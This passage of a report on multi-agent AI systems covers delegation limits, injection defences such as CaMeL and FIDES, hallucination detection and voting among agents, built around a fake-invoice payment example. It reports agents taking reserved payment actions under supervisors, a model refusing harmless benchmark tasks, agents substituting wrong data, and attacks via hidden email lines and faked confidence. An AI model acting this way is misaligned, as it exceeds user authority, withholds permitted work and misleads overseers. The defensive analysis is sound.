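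Agents can exceed the authority a user gave them when work is delegated, even without an attacker. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user had reserved some actions for later approval. In one task, the agents had to check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but not pay anyone. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks and networks of equal peers did so in 0.7%, but teams under supervisors did so in 11.7%. The rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. The supervised teams also completed more tasks, 97.1% compared with 86.1% for the peer networks.

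Xu and colleagues propose that delegation may copy or narrow the user's authority but never widen it. They tested two ways to enforce this. Checking each call against the user's original request reduced unauthorised actions in every model set-up and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. Passing a policy down the chain, with each agent able only to narrow it, blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required and lowered completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. One likely reason is that when an agent narrows the policy too far, no agent below it can correct the mistake.

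Either check has to run outside the model, as other access limits do, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to approval steps.

Fixed paths would have stopped Triedman and colleagues' attack if the task did not involve running code, because a false error report couldn't have triggered the agent that runs code. Fixed paths don't help in case A, where every message follows a permitted path and the orchestrator is supposed to request a payment.

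### The cost in usefulness

These designs score very well for security on benchmarks but complete fewer ordinary tasks. The table compares systems with and without each defence. The FIDES results are from May 2025 and use AgentDojo, with usefulness averaged over its four environments. The multi-CaMeL results are from October 2026 and use MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents.

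| Defence and model | Successful attacks, without → with | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| Multi-CaMeL, GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0% | 78% → 25% |
| Multi-CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0% | 76% → 27% |
| Multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 87% → 66% |
| Multi-CaMeL, Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0% | 69% → 53% |

In their summary, Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent runs under the same policies, which block much of its work. FIDES's completion rate is 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's.

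The zeros should also be read in light of how the data was labelled. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels were in the right places from the start. A company would have to guess where attacks might come from. FIDES also needed its policies, since 21 attacks succeeded without them.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-CaMeL without data policies. Their 0% attack success rate therefore means that no injection added an action, but it is little evidence of protection against false account numbers. Giving each agent its own CaMeL had already reduced the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, or about nine successful attacks in 4,745 attempts. All of these used boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them. The argument that untrusted text can't reach a planner is better evidence for the design than this small difference.

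Stronger models seem to cope better with the restrictions. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security benchmark. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91% to 84%. But the strongest models resisted almost all of these attacks even without the restrictions, so the benchmark can't measure how much the restrictions protected them. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's 0% attack success rate doesn't mean it would resist attackers who adapt.

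Competitors report worse results for CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (June 2026) ran it on AgentDojo and found that it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 but let some attacks through. SecureClaw's designers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their tests and had little incentive to tune it. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simple filters, since it has to write a program, rewrite it after errors and call a second model to read untrusted text. On screen-based tasks, Foerster and colleagues' version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

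Even these figures may be optimistic. Wang and colleagues point out that most benchmarks use tasks that the user's request fully specifies, which favours defences that stop an agent from acting on what it reads. Many real requests are open-ended, such as "do whatever this set-up guide says". FIDES had trouble with AgentDojo's banking tasks because many of them require the agent to follow instructions in a file.

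Newer designs are meant to recover some of the lost work. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a quarantined agent can use tools, and its labels restrict its tool calls only after it has read untrusted data.

Paying invoices suits this kind of defence better than most work does, because the steps are the same every week. The company could have a programmer write the plan once and use a model only to read the emails.

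### An invented number with a trusted label

Labels record where a value came from, not whether it is true. In case B, the label given to the invented number determines whether the payment goes through.

If the company treats all email as untrusted, the number is untrusted too, because the model produced it while reading an email. The policy on `pay` then blocks the transfer. The company wrote that policy to stop attackers, but it also catches the hallucination. *APPA* (2026) is designed to cover both cases. It treats the model as untrusted whether a harmful tool call results from an injection, a hallucination or bad reasoning.

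But suppose the company trusts email from suppliers whose identity its mail server has verified. All the reading agent's inputs are then trusted, so the number it invents also counts as trusted, and a policy that requires only that data be trusted allows the payment. The same happens if the privileged model writes an invented number directly into its program.

One test run by Peters-Gill and colleagues is a harmless example of this. A user asked the system to look at two people's websites and send them feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its plan before seeing either site, and included a message saying it was "very impressed with the clean design" of one of them. That site contained only a greeting, an email address and an injection. Multi-CaMeL blocked the injection but sent the invented praise, and the researchers count the task as completed.

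Costa and colleagues describe a riskier case. The user asked the model to change a password if any recent bank transaction looked suspicious. FIDES had hidden the transactions' untrusted descriptions, and the model could have queried them. Instead, it classified a large payment as suspicious based on the amount alone and changed the password. This broke no policy, because the model had read only trusted data.

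A policy that names the required source is safer than one that accepts data from any trusted source. If the account number has to come from the supplier's record, the interpreter will reject a number that the planner invented or that came from an email. The interpreter can't detect an error in the record itself, such as a number that an agent invented months earlier and an employee approved.

Isolation can also reduce hallucination by giving a model a way to report that a text doesn't contain enough information to answer. In multi-CaMeL, the form that a quarantined model fills in often has a field for this. The reading agent in case B had no such field. With one, it might have left the account number blank.

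Isolation can also hide mistakes that a planner might otherwise notice. In tests on industrial equipment records, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that some agents, when they couldn't get the data they were asked for, returned data for a different machine or period instead. The parent agent had already written its program, so it carried on with the wrong data.

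## Which defences target hallucination?

A data policy stops the invented account number in case B only if it treats the supplier's email as untrusted. Other defences target the invention itself, mostly by comparing what the model wrote with other information, such as a document, the model's other answers or the company's records. Some of the comparisons that expose the invented number would accept the attacker's number in case A.

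### Grounding answers in a source

Grounding means having a model answer from documents that the software supplies instead of from what it learned in training. In the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the context, with an instruction to answer only from those passages. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, describes grounding in sources approved in advance. This makes answers easier to trace and makes it safer for the model to refuse when the sources contain no evidence.

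*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence that grounding works. The researchers wanted to study invented answers and had to withhold the passages that came with their questions, because models given the passages made too few errors to study.

The method assumes that the search finds the right passage, that the model sticks to it, and that the passage is true. Case B breaks the second assumption, because the reading agent had the email in its context but made up an account number that the email didn't contain. A stricter version would catch this by making the agent quote the line containing the account number and having ordinary code search the email for that line.

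Case A breaks the third assumption. The attacker's number is in the email, so the quotation check succeeds. Better grounding could make things worse, because a model that follows its sources more closely will copy a forged number more reliably. An approved collection would keep the forgery out, but the accounts inbox has to stay open to outsiders. RAG also gives attackers another place to plant text, since anyone who can add a page to the collection can write a passage for the search to find.

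### Checking one claim at a time

An invented detail can be easy to miss in a mostly correct answer. Claim checking splits the answer into statements that are true or false on their own, looks for evidence about each, and marks it as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The reading agent's record would become separate claims about the supplier, the goods, the amount and the account number, so a false claim would be judged separately from the three correct ones.

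Jamshidi and colleagues scored their chains of agents this way. One part of their score treats a claim as completely unsupported if no reference fact is similar enough to it. The final score gives more weight to a language-model judge when the references are a poor match.

That is a sensible way to score every claim, but it relies most on the judge when there is little evidence to check its verdict against. An invented account number would have nothing to be checked against unless the references include the supplier's bank details. For a payment, it would be safer to treat "no matching fact" as a reason to stop.

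The result of the check in case A also depends on the choice of evidence, because the email supports the attacker's number while the supplier's record contradicts it. In case B, checking the email is enough to show that the number has no support.

In chain-of-verification, the model fact-checks its own draft before finalising it. This takes less work than building a collection of evidence, but it only helps if the check is more reliable than the draft. A model that rechecked the forged invoice would read the same hidden line, so it might repeat its mistake.

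Benchmarks have started to use claim checks too. Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, now compares each piece of work with the task's source documents. Work that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

### Rewarding a blank answer

A model can also learn to decline to answer when it doesn't know. Most benchmarks reward guessing, so part of the remedy is to change the scoring. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which tests both what a model knows and whether it recognises what it doesn't know. A right answer adds to the score, a wrong one subtracts the same amount, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged.

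Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, a model gains on average by guessing whenever it is more than 50% confident. That threshold is reasonable for a quiz, but the reading agent needed 99.95% confidence before recording a number for an $18,400 payment. Even a model that had learned the 50% threshold perfectly would guess far too often for this job.

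The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dropped questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its answers were wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined).

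Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%. Even the model with the best score gives a wrong answer more often than not when it doesn't have the right one. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%, so they answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes third at 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. The rate is also a poor guide to how often an agent would invent a supplier's account number, because the benchmark tests recall, while the reading agent's job is to copy from an email.

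OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours, then restored the originals by the next day. It attributed the changes to ordinary variation between test runs and to fixes. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the model's system card gives barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions. Astra's rate is well below Sol's in both versions, so the comparison between the models is more credible than the percentages themselves.

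OpenAI's system card describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. The test measures how often a model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. Astra did substantially better than Sol on both measures, especially with little time to reason. OpenAI picked conversations likely to cause hallucinations, so it expects much lower error rates in ordinary use.

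A simpler test in the card is closer to an agent's work. The model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol's final message left this out ten times as often as Astra's did. In a team, that omission would leave the next agent with no indication that the search never took place.

Training a model to abstain relies on the model being able to detect when it lacks an answer and having a way to report this. In case B, the record needs a "not found" option, and the model has to use it. In case A, the model has no reason to abstain, because the email contains a number and an explanation of why it changed.

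### Measuring disagreement between answers

DeepSeek-V3's three different wrong birthdays suggest that guessing can be detected from outside the model by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy. It targets confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked which protein mutation a cancer drug targets may name the right one on one attempt and a different one on the next.

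The calculation has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers for most of their tests.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. Another language model judges this.
3. Estimate the probability *p* of each group and compute *H* = −Σ *p* log *p* over the groups.

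The standard version estimates *p* from the probabilities the model gave to the words. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group. It works about as well and needs no access to the model's internals.

Suppose the reading agent processes the email from case B ten times. It invents one account number five times, a second number three times and a third number twice. With natural logarithms,

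*H* = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03.

If all ten answers agree, there is one group with *p* = 1, and *H* = −1 × ln 1 = 0. *H* reaches its maximum for ten answers, ln 10 or about 2.30, when no two agree. A developer chooses a threshold, and the system withholds any answer that scores above it.

The same arithmetic shows what the method can and can't catch in the invoice system:

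| What the agent reads and does | Groups among ten answers | *H* |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the number from a genuine invoice | 10 | 0 |
| Case A: obeys the hidden line every time | 10 | 0 |
| Case A: obeys the hidden line half the time | 5–5 | 0.69 |
| Case B: invents three different numbers | 5–3–2 | 1.03 |
| Case B: invents the same number every time | 10 | 0 |

Comparing the agent's answers can reveal an injection that works only some of the time, because the agent sometimes records the genuine number. An injection that works every time produces the same score as an invoice without one. Taking a hundred answers instead of ten wouldn't help, since they would all match.

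Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. On this scale, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a different answer, and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

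Semantic entropy was a clear improvement, though it still ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order. The grouping step caused some of the errors. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted these as different meanings and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Account numbers avoid this problem because ordinary code can compare the digits.

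For longer texts, the researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the software measured how well the answers agreed with each other and with the original claim. The method combines claim checking with repeated sampling and needs no reference documents.

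### What later work changed

Farquhar and colleagues warned that their method doesn't detect errors that a model makes consistently. Some later descriptions are less careful. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, for example, treats low entropy as a sign that an answer has a factual basis. Case A is a counterexample because the agent's answers all agree, which makes entropy low, but the money still goes to a thief.

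Most of the newer methods address other weaknesses. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) points out that a small sample may miss some of the answers a model could give. For example, if a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, ten samples will all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The paper also points out that sorting answers into separate groups discards information about how similar they are. Kernel language entropy and semantic nearest neighbour entropy address this by measuring degrees of similarity between answers. Even so, the paper concludes that consistently confident hallucinations remain difficult to identify.

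Another weakness is the amount of computing required, since ten answers take about ten times as much as one, plus the comparisons. Semantic entropy probes, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Kossen and colleagues in 2024, are meant to provide a similar signal with less computing. They estimate the entropy from the model's internal activity, so they suit companies that run their own models better than those that rent one.

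Semantic entropy also doesn't match its original accuracy on every test. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), it scored only 0.595 on its own, not far above chance. A detector that combined it with 30 other signals, including how consistent answers are when someone rephrases the question, reached 0.825 in its best run. BEACON's designers had an interest in beating the older method, but the result is a good reason for a company to test a detector on its own documents before relying on it.

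Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy gives a weaker warning when one invention follows from another, a weakness that matters more for teams of agents. Once a model has made something up, it writes the rest of its answer as though that were true, and further inventions follow. In four Qwen3 models of different sizes, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on these follow-on inventions than on the first. The follow-on inventions were also more common, with 10,900 of them compared with 2,858 first ones.

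The imbalance was smaller in larger models. The smallest model produced six follow-on inventions for every first one, and the largest produced about two. Chakrabarti's averages also don't show how well the method separates follow-on inventions from true claims, because true claims could have even lower entropy.

The likely explanation also applies to messages between agents. All the repeated answers start from the same earlier text, so they inherit the same mistake. If the checking agent in case B received the invented number and answered "What is the supplier's account number?" ten times, it would probably repeat that number each time. The company would have to measure disagreement among the reading agent's answers, before the number enters any other agent's context.

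### Checks that ordinary code can make

Tests, typed hand-offs and database lookups are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same result. None of them requires a model to judge whether an answer sounds right.

A test runs an agent's code and compares the result with a requirement. If the agent calls a function that doesn't exist, the program fails, however confidently the agent described it. But a test covers only what its writer thought to check. If an agent that misunderstood the task also writes the tests, the code and the tests may contain the same mistake.

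In a typed hand-off, agents exchange records with fixed fields, and code rejects any record that breaks the rules for a field. For the reading agent's record, the rules could require a positive number in the amount field and either a correctly formed account number or "not found" in the account field.

Some formats also make wrong digits detectable. An IBAN, the account number that European banks use, contains two check digits, chosen so that dividing the result of a fixed calculation on the whole number by 97 leaves a remainder of 1. Swapping two neighbouring digits of the account number always changes the remainder, so this check would catch an agent that wrote 4417 for 4471. Only about one in 97 invented numbers would pass, but the attacker's number in case A always would.

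An exact lookup goes further by checking the value itself. Code takes the supplier's name from the purchase order, finds the account number in the company's record for that supplier, and compares it with the number in the payment request. The attacker's number in case A doesn't match, and neither does the invented number in case B. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the email was or how often the agent would repeat its answer.

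A policy that `pay` accepts only a number taken from that record, as in the CaMeL example, makes the comparison unnecessary.

Either way, the company has to keep agents from editing the record. It also has to take the supplier's name from the purchase order, because an attacker might change the name in the email to point the lookup at a different supplier. A new supplier has no record yet, so an employee still has to confirm the first account number.

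Tests suggest that agents check each other's claims much better when they have independent evidence. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, the agents saw only the prompt and each other's answers, and they often left hallucinations unchanged. Only the scoring software had the reference facts. Ghosh's protocol, which checks claims against records that the agent making the claim didn't write, caught nearly every lie. However, the two studies measured different things, and Ghosh chose claims that records can settle, a category that includes account numbers but not judgements such as "this supplier is reliable".

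### Why an injection filter passes case B

An injection classifier estimates the probability that text contains a planted instruction. The email in case B is genuine and contains none, so the right estimate is close to zero. The reading agent invents the false number only after the classifier has checked the email.

Moving the filter to the messages between agents doesn't help, because the reading agent's record contains only a supplier, an amount and some digits, with no instructions. A classifier that looks for dangerous tool calls would also pass the payment, because the user requested it and the amount matches the purchase order. Training it on more injections wouldn't change this, since even a perfect injection detector would pass case B. Similarly, a perfect measure of disagreement would give a reliable injection in case A a score of zero. A company could lower the filter's threshold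 until it flagged the email, but the filter would then flag nearly every other genuine invoice.

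## Can agents catch each other's errors by voting and review?

A company could have three agents read every invoice and pay only when at least two of them report the same account number. Engineers have long used votes like this to keep a service running when some of its computers fail. Whether the method works for language models depends mostly on how often the models make the same mistake.

### Agreement when some members lie

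Byzantine fault tolerance is a group's ability to agree on one decision even if some members send wrong or inconsistent messages. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease introduced the problem in 1982 with a story about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. If messages can arrive late, a group that has to tolerate *f* bad members needs at least

*n* = 3*f* + 1

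members in total. The group can't wait for everyone, since the bad members might never reply, so it has to decide after *n* − *f* replies. The *f* missing replies might all belong to honest members with slow connections, in which case *f* of the replies that did arrive came from bad members. That leaves *n* − 2*f* honest replies, and these outnumber the bad ones only if *n* is greater than 3*f*. With fewer members, as Haoran Xu, Lei Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, explain, the bad ones can split the honest ones into two groups that commit to conflicting decisions.

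The invoice system can't tolerate one bad agent, even though it has the four agents the bound requires (3 × 1 + 1). The bound applies only when all the agents do the same job. Here, only the reading agent opens the email, so the others can't outvote it on the account number.

Even a group that meets the bound can agree on something disastrous. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free up disk space on a database. It finds a folder called "active" among the backups, takes the name to mean backups still in progress, and orders the deletion of the only usable restore points. The agent has permission to delete files, and the command is correctly written. A classical consensus protocol would ensure that every machine carried out the same deletion in the same order. These protocols assume that fixed rules already determine which commands are valid, and no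 fixed rule covers what the agent misunderstood. Similarly, if the company kept its payment records on four synchronised servers, all four would record the $18,400 transfer to the wrong account.

Haoran Xu and colleagues found a related problem in their own protocol, which issues a signed certificate when at least 2*f* + 1 agents support a verdict. Suppose eight honest agents judge whether the evidence supports a claim, and split five to three for "insufficient". Two bad agents then vote "supported", tying the vote at five each. The protocol's published tie-break rule favours "supported", so the bad agents obtain a valid certificate for the verdict that most honest agents rejected. A four-line change that requires a clear majority fixes this.

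### The arithmetic of three voters

Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Now suppose that half of each agent's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as a badly scanned page. All three are wrong together 5% of the time. The rest of the time, each errs independently with probability *q* = 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%, which keeps each agent's total at 10%. The majority is then wrong with probability

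0.05 + 0.95 × [3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³] ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%.

Adding more voters would push this down towards 5% but never below it.

| Source of the errors | One agent wrong | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent errs independently | 10% | 2.8% |
| Half of each agent's errors affect all three | 10% | 5.8% |
| One injected document in every ten fools all three | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, voting does not help. If the email in case A fools all three readers, the vote fails every time the attacker sends that email.

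When the answer is an account number rather than a yes or no, three agents that each invent one will usually invent different numbers, so no number gets two votes and the company can stop the payment. Voting works fairly well in case B for this reason, as does asking one model repeatedly. It doesn't work in case A, because the readers all copy the same number from the same email.

### How often models make the same mistake

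Using models from different developers does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more than others, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would make any test-takers agree more often than chance, but shared errors make voting less reliable whatever their cause.

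Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted the correlation into a number of votes. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. If *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, *k* judges are worth

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. The measured *φ* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time. Its best member scored 71.8% alone, while a simulation of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates scored about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is good but far from the near certainty that nine independent votes would provide.

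People often disagree about these sentences too, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Kohli estimates that differences in difficulty explain only 7% to 14% of the gap on this set of questions. Models also share errors on tasks other than language puzzles. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek predicted the stock market, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors had been independent.

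Averages over pairs of models can hide how often every model is wrong at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no method that picks one of the models' answers can score above 94.8% on that set. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted a shared failure rate of only about 2%. Seventeen is a small number of problems, but the confidence interval for the observed rate (3.0% to 8.1%) still excludes that prediction.

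In the simplest form of review, one agent makes a claim and another accepts or rejects it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a version of this in which two models judge the same claims. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

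Researchers read the judgements of 15 open models from their internal activity. The correlation between paired models was 0.36 when both came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the researchers read the judgements another way.

By this formula, if two checkers each wrongly accept 10% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each checker's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces that share to 2.0%. A company choosing a second checker should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

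Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, if both models answer yes when asked whether 61 is smaller than 72, and yes again when asked separately whether it is larger, they share at least one error. The check misses errors when both models give consistent but wrong answers, as they would if a convincing forged invoice misled them both.

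### Treating wrong answers as crashes

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily than most on its agents' errors being independent. The system is named after a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The system breaks a task into small actions and gives each one to five agents. Software groups similar answers, and the largest group wins. If the vote is too close, the system adds agents, up to 13.

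The paper treats a model's error like a computer crash. A group needs only 2*f* + 1 members to survive *f* crashes, because a crashed computer stops responding and the others can ignore it. But a model that makes an error still returns an answer, which looks like any other. Patel and colleagues justify the comparison by arguing that models don't try to defeat the vote and that their errors differ. The first reason holds for hallucination but not for a model that an attacker has manipulated, and studies of correlated errors contradict the second.

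The paper's own mathematics can test the assumption. If each agent errs 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 13 is wrong about once in a million actions, comfortably within the standard. The paper also has a formula for correlated errors:

error rate ≤ (1 − *ρ*) × (error rate if independent) + *ρp*.

Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between different model families. With *p* = 5%, the second term alone is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than 1,000 times the 3.4 per million in the paper's headline. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39 on a different and more ambiguous task, which would give about 20,000 errors per million.

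The paper nevertheless concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99. This seems to come from an inverted formula. Solving the equation above for 13 agents gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005.

In invoice reconciliation, one of the paper's three test areas, the method could also count two slightly different account numbers as votes for the same answer, because it groups answers by their embeddings. Comparing the digits exactly would fix that, but not the errors that the agents share. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct those shared errors.

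### Weighting votes by confidence

Votes from more reliable agents could count for more. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) weight each answer by the agent's confidence. Each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, and the number of supporters matters only in a tie.

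Zheng and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. In the simpler one, the agent states a number from 0 to 1 along with its answer. In the other, a small classifier estimates from the model's internal activity whether the answer is correct. They report that groups of seven could tolerate six bad agents, although the classical bound allows only two.

This doesn't refute the bound, which assumes that bad members can lie about anything, including their confidence. The bad agents in the experiments appear to have been weaker models answering as accurately as they could. In the maths test with stated confidence and a fully connected network, the seven agents were right 70% of the time on average before they exchanged any messages. Even if the one good agent was always right, the six "malicious" ones must have averaged about 65%.

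The version with the classifier faced a harder test, since all six bad agents started with wrong answers, and the group still reached the right answer every time. But each test had only ten questions, which the researchers had picked because strong models got them right and weak models often didn't. Even with randomly chosen questions, ten out of ten would be compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. With the simpler version, the group got only two to four questions out of ten right on a safety task.

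Lee and colleagues, who count both faulty and adversarial agents as Byzantine, tested an attack in which an adversarial agent gives a weak model's answer and reports a confidence of 1.0. Because the method selects the most confident answer, one such agent can determine the whole group's answer.

### Score, filter, refine

Lee and colleagues' alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what agents report about themselves. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. It then repeats three steps, six times in the experiments:

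1. **Score.** The agent reads its neighbours' answers and scores each one itself.
2. **Filter.** Among the answers that scored lower than its own, it discards the worst, up to a limit of *F*. This is the number of bad neighbours that the system should withstand.
3. **Refine.** It reconsiders its answer in the light of the remaining ones and their scores, and may keep the answer it had.

Discarding neighbours could cut an agent off from the group, so the network needs enough links. For any two separate sets of agents, at least one set must contain an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside that set. Information can then spread from at least one agent to all the others even after every agent discards *F* neighbours. Seven agents that can all message each other meet this condition for *F* = 3. A star network fails it even for *F* = 1, because each outer agent's only neighbour is the orchestrator,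 and an agent that discarded it would receive no messages.

The main tests used four strong agents, two weaker ones and one adversary. The table gives the average accuracy of all seven in a fully connected network, before and after the exchange.

| Questions | Strong and weak models | Confidence weighting | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5, GPT-4o | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
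| 100 maths problems | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| MATH-500, 500 maths problems | Two small Qwen models | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |

The new method withstands the false-confidence attack, but it mostly preserves the agents' existing accuracy and adds little to it except with the small models. On the commonsense questions, the strong agents were right 83% of the time before the exchange and 82% afterwards.

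In a test with GPT-5.6 Sol, four copies of the model faced three adversaries on a set of competition maths problems. All four copies solved every problem on their own, so a simple vote at the start would have been right every time, by four to three. Their accuracy fell to 93% after six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus, and to 10% with confidence weighting.

The method also takes a lot of compute, since seven agents and six rounds require 91 model calls for each question. Lee and colleagues prove that filtering removes answers an agent scores poorly, but this does not guarantee that the remaining answers are correct. An overconfident agent may give its own mistake a high score and discard the correct answers. The experiments used only one kind of adversary, which never tried to influence the scoring. A real attacker could include an instruction in an answer to score it 1.0.

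### What debate adds

In a debate, agents read each other's reasoning and then revise their answers. Theorists disagree about whether this should help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares two 2025 proofs. Hu and colleagues prove that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. In Choi and colleagues' model, debate makes the agents more alike but doesn't change their average chance of being right.

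Most experiments can't show whether agents catch each other's errors, because agents that debate also get extra rounds to reconsider their answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by having three copies of a model either debate for three rounds or reconsider their answers alone for three rounds. The researchers repeated this with three small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

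Debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point over a simple vote on the first answers for two of the models, and by a smaller amount that could be chance for the third. The share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after debate than after each agent reconsidered alone. In longer debates, the three agents' answers were worth little more than one independent answer. Unanimity after a debate is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than unanimity before it.

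The agents often seemed to change their answers before reasoning about the argument. Batra and colleagues interrupted them just after they had read the others' messages and forced an immediate answer. Among the Qwen agents that changed their answers in a debate, 65% already gave their new answer at that point, compared with 22% of those that changed their answers when working alone. Much of their later reasoning justified a choice they had already made. A claim that the sender had a good track record influenced all three models more than professional credentials did, and an attacker can easily make such a claim.

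These were small models, and copies of one another, so larger and more varied teams may do better. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), the debaters were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. After two rounds of debate, the majority was right in 74.3% of 1,754 debates. In another 10%, only a minority had the right answer.

### Specialist reviewers with a veto

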